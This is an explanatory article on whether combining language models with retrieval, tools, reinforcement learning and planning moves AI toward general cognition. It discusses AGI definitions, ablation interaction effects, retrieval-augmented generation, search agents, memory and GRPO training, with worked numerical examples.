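# Language models combined with retrieval, tools, reinforcement learning and planning: a step toward general cognition?

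## What is being combined, and what it means to be more than the sum

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. ChatGPT and its early rivals were little more than such a model with a chat window attached. Today's strongest AI systems connect the model to other parts, such as search engines, calculators, stores of past work, image encoders, planning programs, and programs that check answers. A composite system is any AI system in which a language model works with parts like these.

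Researchers disagree about whether these combinations are a step toward general cognition, a broad ability to learn and to solve unfamiliar problems, as opposed to skill at particular tasks. A sceptic can call them toolboxes, each useful for the jobs its designers had in mind. An optimist can reply that the human brain also consists of specialised regions, and nobody takes this as proof that people lack general intelligence. The dispute is hard to settle partly because people use both "general" and "more than the sum of the parts" in several senses.

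### The parts

The language model is the main component of nearly all these systems. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model's predictions fit a vast body of text. The model writes text by picking one token (a word or part of a word), adding it to the text and repeating. In most products the weights stay fixed after training, so they hold no information from after the training text was collected. The model also stores nothing between calls, so for it to use yesterday's conversation, another program has to put that conversation back into its input.

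Multimodality means handling several kinds of input or output, such as text, images, sound and movement. In a common design, a smaller network called an encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers in the same form the language model uses for words, and the model then processes the picture and text together. In a cruder design, a separate program first describes the picture in words, so anything the description leaves out never reaches the model.

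Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it to favor those that earn reward. For a language model, the action is a piece of text, and the reward may come from a program that checks a final answer or tests the model's code. RL changes the model's weights, whereas everything else on this list works alongside the model when someone uses it. Researchers can therefore see what RL contributed only by comparing the model before and after this training.

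Retrieval augmentation means fetching documents from an outside store and adding them to the model's input before it generates an answer. The store can hold text that wasn't in the training data, such as this morning's news or a company's private files.

Tool use works through text as well. The model writes a request in a set format that names a program and its inputs. Other software then runs the program and inserts the result into the text. The tool may be a calculator, a web browser, a database or an interpreter that runs code the model has written.

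Planning is choosing a sequence of actions by working out their consequences before acting. Sometimes the language model drafts the plan in prose, and sometimes a conventional planning program searches through possible states of the world for a route to the goal. Such a program requires an exact description of what each action does. Designers often pair either method with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed answer, proof or plan and reports errors.

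The harness is the program around the model that connects these parts. It determines what input the model receives, what information it keeps, which tools it has and when it runs again. Engineers also call it a scaffold, or talk about orchestration. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) describes a composite system by its set of language models L, its set of other components C, and the design D that connects them. The design is easy to overlook, but two teams with identical models and tools can get different results by connecting them differently.

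*The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) gives a comparison that shows how much the system around a model can affect its performance. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Google's Gemini model scored 83.7% when its prompt contained five worked examples, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% with the same kind of prompt. Google also reported a Gemini score of 90.04%, obtained with a program that called the model 32 times on each question, had it reason step by step, and returned the most common answer if enough of the 32 agreed. This moved Gemini from below GPT-4's score to above it without changing Gemini's weights.

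### One request, step by step

Chen and colleagues use a research assistant that accepts pictures as well as text to illustrate how the parts interact. In an invented example, a school caretaker photographs a printed chart of the building's monthly electricity use and asks whether last winter's use was high for a school of that size.

The harness first combines its standing instructions, a list of available tools, any saved notes about this user, the question and the photograph into one input. The image encoder converts the photograph for the model, which then writes out the twelve monthly figures and the floor area printed under the chart.

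The next step is retrieval. Before the request arrived, the retriever split its library into short passages and computed a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one, so that passages on similar subjects have vectors pointing in similar directions. It now computes a vector for the caretaker's question, selects the few passages whose vectors are closest to it in direction, and passes them to the harness, which adds them to the model's input. One of these passages gives typical electricity use per square metre for schools.

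The model then writes a tool request to add the three winter months and divide by the floor area. The harness recognises the format, runs the calculation and appends the answer. On the next call, the model writes that the published figure leaves out electric heating, which the school's chart includes. It then requests a second search, for schools with electric heating, and the loop repeats. Chen and colleagues also build this kind of feedback into their pipeline, where the harness can trigger more retrieval before it releases an answer.

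At the end, a verifier might repeat the arithmetic and confirm that the cited passage contains the number. The caretaker gets a paragraph with a source, and the harness saves the floor area for next time.

No single part could have produced that paragraph. But it would be rash to infer much from this, because an engineer had planned for every step except the remark about heating.

### From cognitive architectures to compound systems

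The idea of building a mind from connected parts is far older than language models. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) trace one version of this idea to production systems, sets of rules that each pair a condition with an action. The logician Emil Post used them in 1943 to rewrite strings of symbols. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later used them to model human problem solving, and their 1972 book on the subject gives this rule for a thermostat: if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace.

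A cognitive architecture combines a list of rules with memory, senses and a way to determine which rule applies when. In Soar, which Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the 1980s, working memory holds the current situation and long-term memory holds rules, facts and past episodes. On each cycle, one group of rules proposes and ranks possible actions, the program picks the best, and another group of rules carries it out. If actions tie or the rules propose none, Soar creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse. ACT-R, from the psychologist John Anderson, is also centred on rules, with separate modules for vision, movement and memory. Anderson aimed to match the timing and errors of people in experiments.

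Marvin Minsky made the most radical case that intelligence comes from combining parts. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he described the mind as a crowd of small agents, none of them intelligent on its own. A child's ability to build a tower of blocks consists of agents for finding a block, getting it and putting it in place. On this account, intelligence comes only from such agents and the way they are organised, so a combination of narrow parts can be general. Minsky did not have a working system that demonstrated this.

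Sumers and colleagues argue that cognitive architectures lost ground in AI because they could handle only subjects that can be described in formal logic and because they needed many hand-written rules. A language model eases both problems because it accepts any text and has, in effect, learned its rules from the internet. The researchers treat the model as a probabilistic production system, which rewrites a string X as X followed by a continuation Y, drawn from a range of possibilities. Retrieval augmentation becomes the sequence Q → QO → QOA, in which an observation and then an answer are added to a question. They surround the model with Soar's kinds of memory and a similar cycle, in which the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it. Their framework provides a vocabulary for describing and designing agents, but it provides no evidence that agents built this way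 become more general.

A few months later, the Berkeley group around Zaharia introduced the term "compound AI system" for a system that tackles AI tasks with several interacting components, including repeated calls to a model, retrievers or outside tools. They made a practical argument with a hypothetical example in which the best model solves 30% of programming-contest problems. Tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%, but drawing many attempts from the existing model and testing each might raise it to 80%. They also valued fresh data, tighter control over output and the freedom to spend more or less on each answer, and they predicted that compound systems would stay ahead even as models improved.

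The boundary between a model and a system is less obvious than the definition suggests. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, a brief for a Georgetown University think tank, draw the line at training. Any number of components that developers train together in one routine form a single model. If something outside that routine transforms the data, the result is a compound system, so even a model with a carefully worded prompt template counts as one. They apply this rule to "mixture of experts" networks, in which a gate sends each input to a few of many subnetworks. Such a network is one model if the gate and the subnetworks were trained together, but a system if the gate chooses among separately trained models. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a product is a model or a system, because companies sell access to a model through an interface that may hide other tools.

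### Three definitions of general cognition

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzle tests, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills. By this definition, a high score proves little unless we also know how wide a range of tasks it covers, how far those tasks are from anything the system has met, and how much built-in knowledge and experience the system needed. A system can reach any level of skill at a fixed task through practice or through a strategy that an engineer hard-codes. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) applies this reasoning to tools in the foundation's newest test, a set of unfamiliar games. Official scores exclude harnesses made for the test because they reflect the intelligence of the people who made them, but this exclusion does not cover general-purpose tools that come with a system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*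 (2026) criticizes Chollet's whole approach on the grounds that tying the definition so closely to one class of abstract puzzle risks measuring aptitude for that class.

Another approach starts from human beings. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists distilled from a century of statistics on human test scores. It has ten entries:

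- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability is worth ten points out of a hundred. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27 and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57. Newer models have replaced both, but the unevenness of GPT-5's scores is still instructive. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing long-term memories.

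Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase "capability contortions" for using a strength to cover for a weakness, and they include retrieval because it can mask missing memory. They also concede that their total score can mislead, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

Google DeepMind's proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also lists ten faculties, but two of them, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the others at once. The other eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. For each faculty, testers would give the same private tasks to a system and to a representative sample of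 adults with at least an upper-secondary education, then report what share of those adults the system beats. Much of this is still a plan. In the public announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outside researchers to build tests for the five abilities with the largest gaps in evaluation, including metacognition and learning.

The DeepMind group takes nearly the opposite position on tools from Hendrycks and colleagues. It recommends testing the whole system, including any built-in tools and modules, because companies often do not disclose how their systems work inside, the parts may be hard to separate, and a bare model's score would not predict how the product performs. The taxonomy concerns what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, which they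 compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A test of memory for historical events, for example, becomes a test of web search if the system can go online. They suggest giving the human participants the same tools. That makes the comparison fair, but the test then measures how well both sides search rather than what they remember.

A model may fail every question about a small town's bylaws until an engineer connects it to an index of them, and then answer every question correctly. Burnell and colleagues would count this as a success if the index ships with the product, because they would then treat it as part of the system being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues would say that the system can search but still has not learned the bylaws. On Chollet's definition, it matters whether the engineer built the index with these questions in mind. Someone who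 reports that a composite system has become "more general" could be using any of these three standards.

### Three senses of "more than the sum"

The most exact sense is statistical. An ablation is an experiment that removes or adds one part of a system and holds the rest fixed, to see what the part contributes. With two parts A and B, four versions of the system are possible, and if f is the score of each version, the interaction effect is

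I = f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

This is the gain from using the two parts together beyond the sum of their separate gains. "Neither" usually means the plain language model, since without it there would be nothing to score.

Two invented examples show how the formula behaves. The table gives each score as a percentage and as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures.

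| Parts present | Example 1: score | Example 1: log-odds | Example 2: score | Example 2: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | −1.39 | 60 | 0.41 |
| A only | 30 | −0.85 | 90 | 2.20 |
| B only | 35 | −0.62 | 90 | 2.20 |
| A and B | 70 | 0.85 | 98 | 3.89 |
| Interaction I | +25 | +0.93 | −22 | −0.10 |

In the first example, A adds 10 points and B adds 15, so the score would be 45 if the gains simply added up. With both, the system scores 70, and the extra 25 points come from combining them. The interaction is positive on both scales, so it is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the scoring.

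In the second example, the interaction of −22 points comes from the 100% ceiling, not from the parts getting in each other's way. Adding the two gains predicts 60 + 30 + 30 = 120%, which no system can score, so even a perfect 100% would have given an interaction of −20. Log-odds have no ceiling. Each part alone multiplies the odds of success by six, from 1.5 to 9, so two independent sixfold improvements would give odds of 54 to 1, or 98.2%. The system scored 98%, so on this scale the parts work independently. Neither scale is the true one, and percentage points are more useful to someone who cares how many more tasks get done. Near a ceiling, however, they can't be used to tell whether two parts help each other.

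Many published ablations run only three of the four versions, testing the full system and the system with each part removed in turn, but not the plain model. In the first example, removing A lowers the score by 35 points and removing B lowers it by 40. These drops add up to 75 points, although the full system beats the plain model by only 50. The extra 25 points equal the interaction, which is included in both drops. Calculating it requires the plain model's score. The estimate is also noisy because it combines the errors of four scores. If each version in the first example ran on its own set of 100 tasks, the standard error of I would be about 9 points.

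People also say that a whole exceeds its parts when it has an ability that no part has. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to tools including a code browser and a debugger, is a good candidate. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was the first agent based on a language model to discover a "zero-day", a software flaw unknown to the program's maintainers. A debugger can run a program but cannot suggest where it might break, and a language model without tools cannot run anything. But this standard is easy to meet. A car meets it, because neither its engine nor its wheels can drive alone. A combination can also meet it without any interaction between the parts. If the pass mark in the first example were 40 and the gains simply added up to 45, each part alone would fail and the pair would pass.

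Success on unfamiliar tasks without redesign bears most directly on general cognition. The test is to freeze the whole system, including the harness, and then give it problems its builders did not have in mind. A system can show a large interaction between its parts on one benchmark and still fail this test, because the engineers may have tuned the fit between those parts for that benchmark. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) separates general improvements from benchmark-specific tuning on the ARC-AGI-3 games. A general change to the harness raised average scores in all four model settings, by roughly 1.4 to 7.3 points, but a harness specialised for the games still did better in every setting.

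### When the model absorbs the part

A part's contribution can also disappear with time, when a later model does by itself what the added part did for an earlier one. This is internalisation, which Schiestle and Imbrie call system-to-model innovation. The clearest of their several cases is step-by-step reasoning. Users first got models to do this by asking in the prompt. OpenAI then used RL to train it into its o1 model, and the special prompt became unnecessary. The ARC Prize Foundation expects the best and most general harness ideas to keep moving into models in this way.

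Another of their cases is only a partial merger. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, combined them into one network and beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. But the tree search that looks ahead through possible moves remained a separate program, and DeepMind had also stopped training on human games, so the merger can't explain the whole improvement. In OneGen, from researchers with Ant Group, one model both finds the relevant documents and writes the answer, but the documents stay outside the model. Procedures seem easier to build into the weights than fresh or private information, which a model with fixed weights cannot acquire.

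Goemans and colleagues expect two opposite trends. They argue that basic add-ons help less as models become more competent, while complex arrangements with many steps and tools can help more when the underlying model is strong. Their example of the second trend is a harness that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in 2025. This example does not show how the gain changes with the model, but the interaction formula can measure that if A is the change from an older model to a newer one and B is the added part. Internalisation then appears as a negative interaction, and the second trend as a positive one.

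The ceiling on scores can also make a model appear to have internalised a part when it hasn't. If B in the second invented example is retrieval, it adds 30 points to the old model's score and only 8 to the new one's. But it cuts the old model's errors from 40% to 10%, removing three quarters of them, and the new model's from 10% to 2%, removing four fifths. On the questions it gets wrong alone, the new model needs retrieval as much as the old one did. A harder test, on which the new model alone scores about 60, would show whether it has internalised retrieval. If adding retrieval raises the score to 90, the model has not, and if it raises the score only to 62, the model largely has.

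## Language models with retrieval: looking things up and remembering

Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They connected BART, a language model with only 400 million weights, to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. Engineers have since replaced almost every part of that design, but it is still the easiest to follow because a single probability formula describes the whole system.

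### From question to answer

Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into passages of 100 words, 21 million in all. An encoder network turned each passage z into a vector d(z), and a second encoder turns each incoming question x into a vector q(x). The score of a passage is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The system keeps the few passages with the highest scores and converts those scores into weights that add up to one:

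p(z|x) = exp(d(z)·q(x)) / (the sum of the same expression over the passages kept)

BART then reads the question together with one passage at a time and assigns a probability p(y|x,z) to each possible answer y. The system's final probability for an answer is the weighted average over passages:

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

Suppose someone asks when a town's bridge opened. The correct answer is 1931, and the numbers here are invented.

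| Passage | Score | Weight | Probability of "1931" | Probability of "1913" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of the bridge | 2 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| News item with a misprint | 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Page about another bridge | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.66 | 0.21 |

Training adjusts BART and the question encoder to make correct answers more probable, without needing labels for which passage is the right one. In the example, the bridge's history has 67% of the weight but accounts for 91% of the probability of "1931" (0.60 of 0.66), so training raises its score for questions like this. Lewis and colleagues kept the passage encoder fixed because changing it would have meant recomputing the index.

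Most later systems skip the averaging. The harness puts all the retrieved passages into the input together and leaves the model to compare them.

### What the documents supply and what the model supplies

Lewis and colleagues tested where the answers came from by swapping the Wikipedia index. They asked the system who held each of 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 index it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 index it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the years didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. BART's weights were the same throughout, so the documents determined nearly all of these answers, including the outdated ones.

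BART also contributed some knowledge of its own. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. In another experiment, it wrote quiz clues about Ernest Hemingway. One passage strongly influenced the word "Sun", but its effect faded for the rest of the title *The Sun Also Rises*. Given the opening words, BART could complete the title without any passage, so the passage had cued a title already stored in BART's weights.

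The model matters much more when one search is not enough. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 830 questions that each combine several obscure clues. Student annotators spent over 400 hours checking which documents support each answer. The collection is fixed at about 100,000 documents, so experimenters can change the retriever and the model separately. The retrievers included BM25, an old method that matches words, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares vectors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

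| Model | With BM25 | With the vector retriever | Given all the supporting documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | not reported |

GPT-4.1 could answer almost every question once it had the right documents, so it failed mostly when it didn't find them. The same is true of Qwen3-32B, which trails GPT-4.1 by 25 points when both must search with the vector retriever but by only 10 when neither has to search. Qwen3-32B made about one search per question, despite instructions to use the tool.

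GPT-5's result with BM25 is the best evidence here that a language model and a retriever can do something together that neither can do alone. BM25's top 100 results for the full question contain 4.7% of the supporting documents. GPT-5 made about 23 searches per question and saw five results each time, or at most 116 documents, yet it found 61.7% of the supporting documents. Since the retriever was the same, the difference came from the queries GPT-5 wrote and what it learned between queries.

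A model that searches well also depends less on a good retriever. Switching from BM25 to the vector retriever added 21 points for GPT-4.1 and 14 for GPT-5. A ceiling effect doesn't explain GPT-5's smaller gain, because the gain was also smaller in log-odds (0.62, compared with 1.17 for GPT-4.1). In this comparison, a better model and a better retriever interact negatively, because each makes up for some of what the other lacks.

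### Training a model to search

Retrieving only once, before any reasoning, can fail when one lookup depends on the result of another. If a question asks where the architect of a certain library was born, the system can't look up the birthplace until it knows the architect. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative as a loop. At each step the model chooses whether to search, reason, use another tool or stop, based on everything it has gathered so far.

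A prompt can ask for this behavior, but Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, used RL to train it. Their model writes out some reasoning and then a query between two special markers. The harness runs the query against Wikipedia, inserts three passages and lets the model continue, until it gives an answer or runs out of turns. The reward r is 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. Training maximises

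E[r(x, y)] − β D(π, π₀)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty, with strength β, that grows as the trained model π drifts from the original model π₀. Training includes no examples of good searches and no reward for searching itself.

The record of each attempt mixes the model's own words with retrieved text, and ordinary training would adjust the model as if it had written both. Jin and colleagues excluded the retrieved text from the update, which raised the average score of their 7-billion-weight model from 34.3% to 43.1%.

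They also published results with retrieval, RL, both and neither, which is enough to calculate an interaction effect. The table shows this effect for the 7-billion-weight model, averaging three datasets whose questions mostly need one fact and four whose questions need several facts in sequence.

| Questions | Neither | RL only | Retrieval only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 22.7 | 34.6 | 44.2 | 52.5 | −3.6 |
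| Several facts | 14.6 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 36.1 | +8.3 |
| All seven datasets | 18.1 | 27.6 | 30.4 | 43.1 | +3.2 |

The overall +3.2 is modest and disappears in log-odds, but it combines two opposite results whose signs stay the same in log-odds. When one fact is enough, a single retrieval already provides most of the gain, and training adds less than it would without retrieval. Retrieval and training together add more than the sum of their separate gains when each search depends on the last.

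This comparison is flawed because the two versions without RL used a model already tuned to follow instructions, while the RL versions started from a raw model without that tuning. When RL also starts from the instruction-tuned model, the interaction on several-fact questions shrinks to +4.7. It is slightly positive (+2.6) for an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion weights, and negative for the raw model of that size. The version with both retrieval and RL could also search repeatedly, which the retrieval-only version couldn't. Repeated searching alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, since two methods that prompted the 7-billion-weight model to search repeatedly without RL training averaged 23.9% and 20.6%, worse than retrieving once.

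Five of the seven datasets were not used in training, so the skill carried over to new questions of a familiar kind. It did not carry over to BrowseComp-Plus, where a larger Search-R1 model scored 10.4% with the vector retriever, the same as Qwen3-32B, and made fewer than two searches per question. They are different Qwen models, so this doesn't compare one model before and after training. Jin and colleagues had trained on questions that mostly need one or two searches, which may be why the model learned to search so little.

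Work from 2026 has tried richer rewards and harnesses. *Search-G1* (2026) varies the reward according to whether the model could have answered without searching and whether its answer relied on what it found, because a reward for correctness does not distinguish needless searches from necessary ones. *Harness-1* (2026) gives the agent tools for sorting and checking what it finds, as well as for searching. When the researchers switched off all the sorting and checking aids, the trained agent kept searching, but the share of relevant documents it ended up with fell from about 58% to 51%. Even with these aids available, training produced an agent that did little except search unless the researchers added a reward for using a range of tools.

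*KARL* (2026) describes another search agent trained by RL. Replacing its vector retriever with another of similar quality hardly changed the results, so the agent had apparently learned to search in general rather than just adapting to one retriever.

### Searching without a retriever

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, went further and removed the retriever. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the BrowseComp-Plus documents as plain files, along with ordinary command-line tools for matching exact text, opening files and running short scripts. Accuracy rose from 69.0% with the vector retriever to 80.0% without it, and the cost fell by 29%.

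The file-searching agent did more with the documents it found, such as checking an exact phrase or picking out a name for the next search. Finding more documents was not the main reason for its higher score. It correctly answered 176 questions that the retriever-based agent got wrong, and for 142 of those the retriever had already returned at least one document containing the answer. The two agents also ran in different harnesses, which may account for some of the 11 points. In a smaller test on 100 questions, however, the much cheaper GPT-5.4 nano scored 61% with only a file reader and a text-matching tool, against 45% with the vector retriever.

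This is a partial case of internalisation. An embedding model previously judged which passages were related in meaning to a question. The language model now does that itself by choosing words to search for, but the documents remain outside the model.

This works less well as the collection grows, and an index is worth having once the collection is too large to search without one. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents by adding irrelevant web pages, accuracy fell by 13.6 points and the agent needed more than twice as many tool calls. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 of the 100 runs reached their limit on tool calls.

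### When documents do harm

Irrelevant documents also hurt ordinary retrieval, but less consistently. Chen, Ma and colleagues added web pages until their collection held 9.8 million documents. Their Qwen3-32B system's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the vector retriever but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. They suggest that BM25, which gives more weight to rare words, could better estimate how rare each word is from a larger collection.

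In those experiments, the extra documents made the right ones harder to find. Retrieved text can also lower a model's accuracy. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset in the Search-R1 study whose questions require several facts, the 7-billion-weight model scored 25.0% without retrieval and 23.5% with three retrieved passages, and the 3-billion-weight model went from 24.4% to 22.6%. These drops are small, but the same procedure raised the larger model's score on Natural Questions by more than 21 points. A likely explanation is that passages retrieved using the whole question often cover the wrong part of it, and the model uses them anyway.

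Conversely, a model may disregard a document that conflicts with its training. *CMI-Mem* (2026) reports a memory test in which the stored facts are deliberately false and the system must repeat them. A small model and a much larger one each scored 44.2 when managing the same kind of store. The paper cautions that this score may not measure the store at all, because the same model wrote the final answers in both cases and may have noticed the conflict and answered from its own knowledge.

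### Does an outside store count as memory?

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories, based on everyday requests such as summarising the ending of a novel draft from yesterday, repeating a grocery list, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. They exclude outside tools from the tests because they regard retrieval as a "capability contortion" that hides two weaknesses. The first is a model's unreliable recall of what is already in its weights. The second, which they consider more serious, is the lack of any memory of the system's own experience that updates as the system works. They make the same complaint about very long inputs, which take a lot of computation and don't scale to weeks of accumulated work.

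The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the classic argument for the other side in "The Extended Mind" (1998). Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. In their view, it makes no difference whether the information is inside the skull. The argument covers the notebook but not every book in the library. Otto always has the notebook at hand, consults it easily and trusts it without further checking, and he wrote the entries because he had once accepted them.

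By these conditions, a file of notes that an agent writes for itself and that its harness always loads has a decent claim to be memory. A copy of Wikipedia has a weaker claim, since the agent never accepted its contents. In both cases, it is doubtful whether the trust condition is met. BART repeated whatever its index contained about world leaders, but if the suspicion in *CMI-Mem* is correct, some newer models override their notes.

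Critics of the definition also say that its rule against workarounds is arbitrary. Step-by-step reasoning uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic, yet Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a mode that allows it. And a system made of several parts might think well as a whole, so removing a part before the test would be like testing a person with one brain region switched off. This is a fair objection to the rule as a definition of general intelligence. The rule is still useful to someone who wants to know whether a model learns from experience, because they have to distinguish learning from storing information and looking it up.

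Most of the test items don't separate remembering from looking things up. A notebook can hold a grocery list, for example, and Hendrycks and colleagues forbid notebooks rather than asking for something a notebook can't provide. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the related point that the definition as a whole covers many domains but does not require transfer to novel conditions. Tests designed for memory systems have the same gap. Such systems score roughly 68% to 85% on LongMemEval, a widely used test, but according to *Beyond Recall* (2026), every correct answer in it is a fact that someone literally stated in an earlier conversation.

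### What learning adds to a notebook

Learning also lets people generalise to cases that nobody has described to them. A language model with retrieval might draft letters for a lawyer and store every correction she makes. Over six months, she softens the demands only in letters to old clients, but never explains this. When she asks for a letter to an old client about a boundary dispute, similarity search returns her corrections to earlier letters about boundaries. The evidence of her habit is spread across dozens of letters on other subjects, and no single correction states the rule. A human assistant would have learned it without trying.

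The notebook can also record patterns if the harness periodically prompts the model to reread its notes and write down any it finds, so that "be gentle with old clients" becomes an entry of its own. This can work when the model can spot the pattern and the evidence fits into its input. It is less promising for skills that are hard to put into words. In one small example, the Search-R1 results, the 7-billion-weight model gained much more from training in how to search than from instructions to search repeatedly. Stronger models follow instructions better, so the gap may be smaller for them.

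The alternative is continual learning, in which the model's weights keep changing while it is in use. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be trained after each experience while the main network stays fixed. What the system learns this way affects everything it writes, without having to search for the right note. But nobody can read an adapter or delete one line of it, as they could with a notebook, and training on new material can damage older abilities. Replacing an index, as Lewis and colleagues did, takes no training.

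Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, call this the only gap in the definition that needs a breakthrough, on the scale of the first reasoning models, rather than ordinary engineering. Khoja co-wrote the definition. Khoja and Hiscott quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggested that a model might update its weights even during a conversation.

Much of the work in 2026 combines the two approaches. *MemRetriever* (2026) uses RL to teach a 4-billion-weight model to search a store of past conversations and discard irrelevant results. This raised answer accuracy from 78.5% to 83.0%. *KARL*'s training also made its model better at condensing search results, even when a different model did the searching. In both systems, the skill of using stored information is in the weights, while the information itself stays outside them. But the weights stop changing when training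 ends, so neither system learns continually. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues list further training, long inputs and explicit memory management as ways to give an agent memory. They also see a growing role for learning while a model is in use.

It is unclear how current models would do on the memory-storage measure, because in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website. A more informative test would put three versions of one model through several weeks of work: one with no memory, one with a notebook, and one with weights that update. The testers would score them only on cases like the lawyer's letter, where the right response follows from the earlier work but appears in no single note. If the version with the notebook did as well as the one with updating weights,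 there would be little reason to keep calling the notebook a contortion.

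## Language models with reinforcement learning: new skills or better use of old ones

Since 2025, researchers have compared many language models before and after reinforcement learning (RL), but they still disagree about whether RL teaches models new ways to reason or only makes them more reliable at things they could already do. If it only makes them more reliable, the range of things a model can do comes almost entirely from pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, and RL cannot extend it.

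### One update, step by step

Most of the dispute concerns RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and the checker gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each answer did than its group:

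A = (r − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the question is how many different pairs five people can form. The answer is 10, because 5 × 4 = 20 counts every pair twice. The model halves the 20 only a quarter of the time, and its four sampled answers are 20, 10, 20 and 20. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer therefore has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58.

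GRPO makes every token of the correct answer more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages. We can estimate the size of the effect by considering only the choice between halving and stopping at 20, and treating the model's preference for each option as one adjustable score. Averaged over the four answers, the gradient is +0.43 for the halving score and −0.43 for the stopping score. With a step size of 0.5, the gap between the scores changes by 0.43, which multiplies the odds of halving by 1.54 and raises its probability from 25% to 34%. Real steps are much smaller, and GRPO also has a clipping rule that removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in a single update. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write out this rule in full in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*.

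If all four answers had been 20, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) calls this a basic limit of the method, because training stalls on any question for which the model never samples a correct answer.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that RL adds little. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so they drew a larger number n, counted the c correct ones and calculated

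pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the share of those picks that contain no correct attempt. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%, while pass@1 is 20%.

The two measures can rank models differently. For example, a base model might solve one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, while an RL-trained version solves them 90% and 0% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 6%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only the first and scores 50%.

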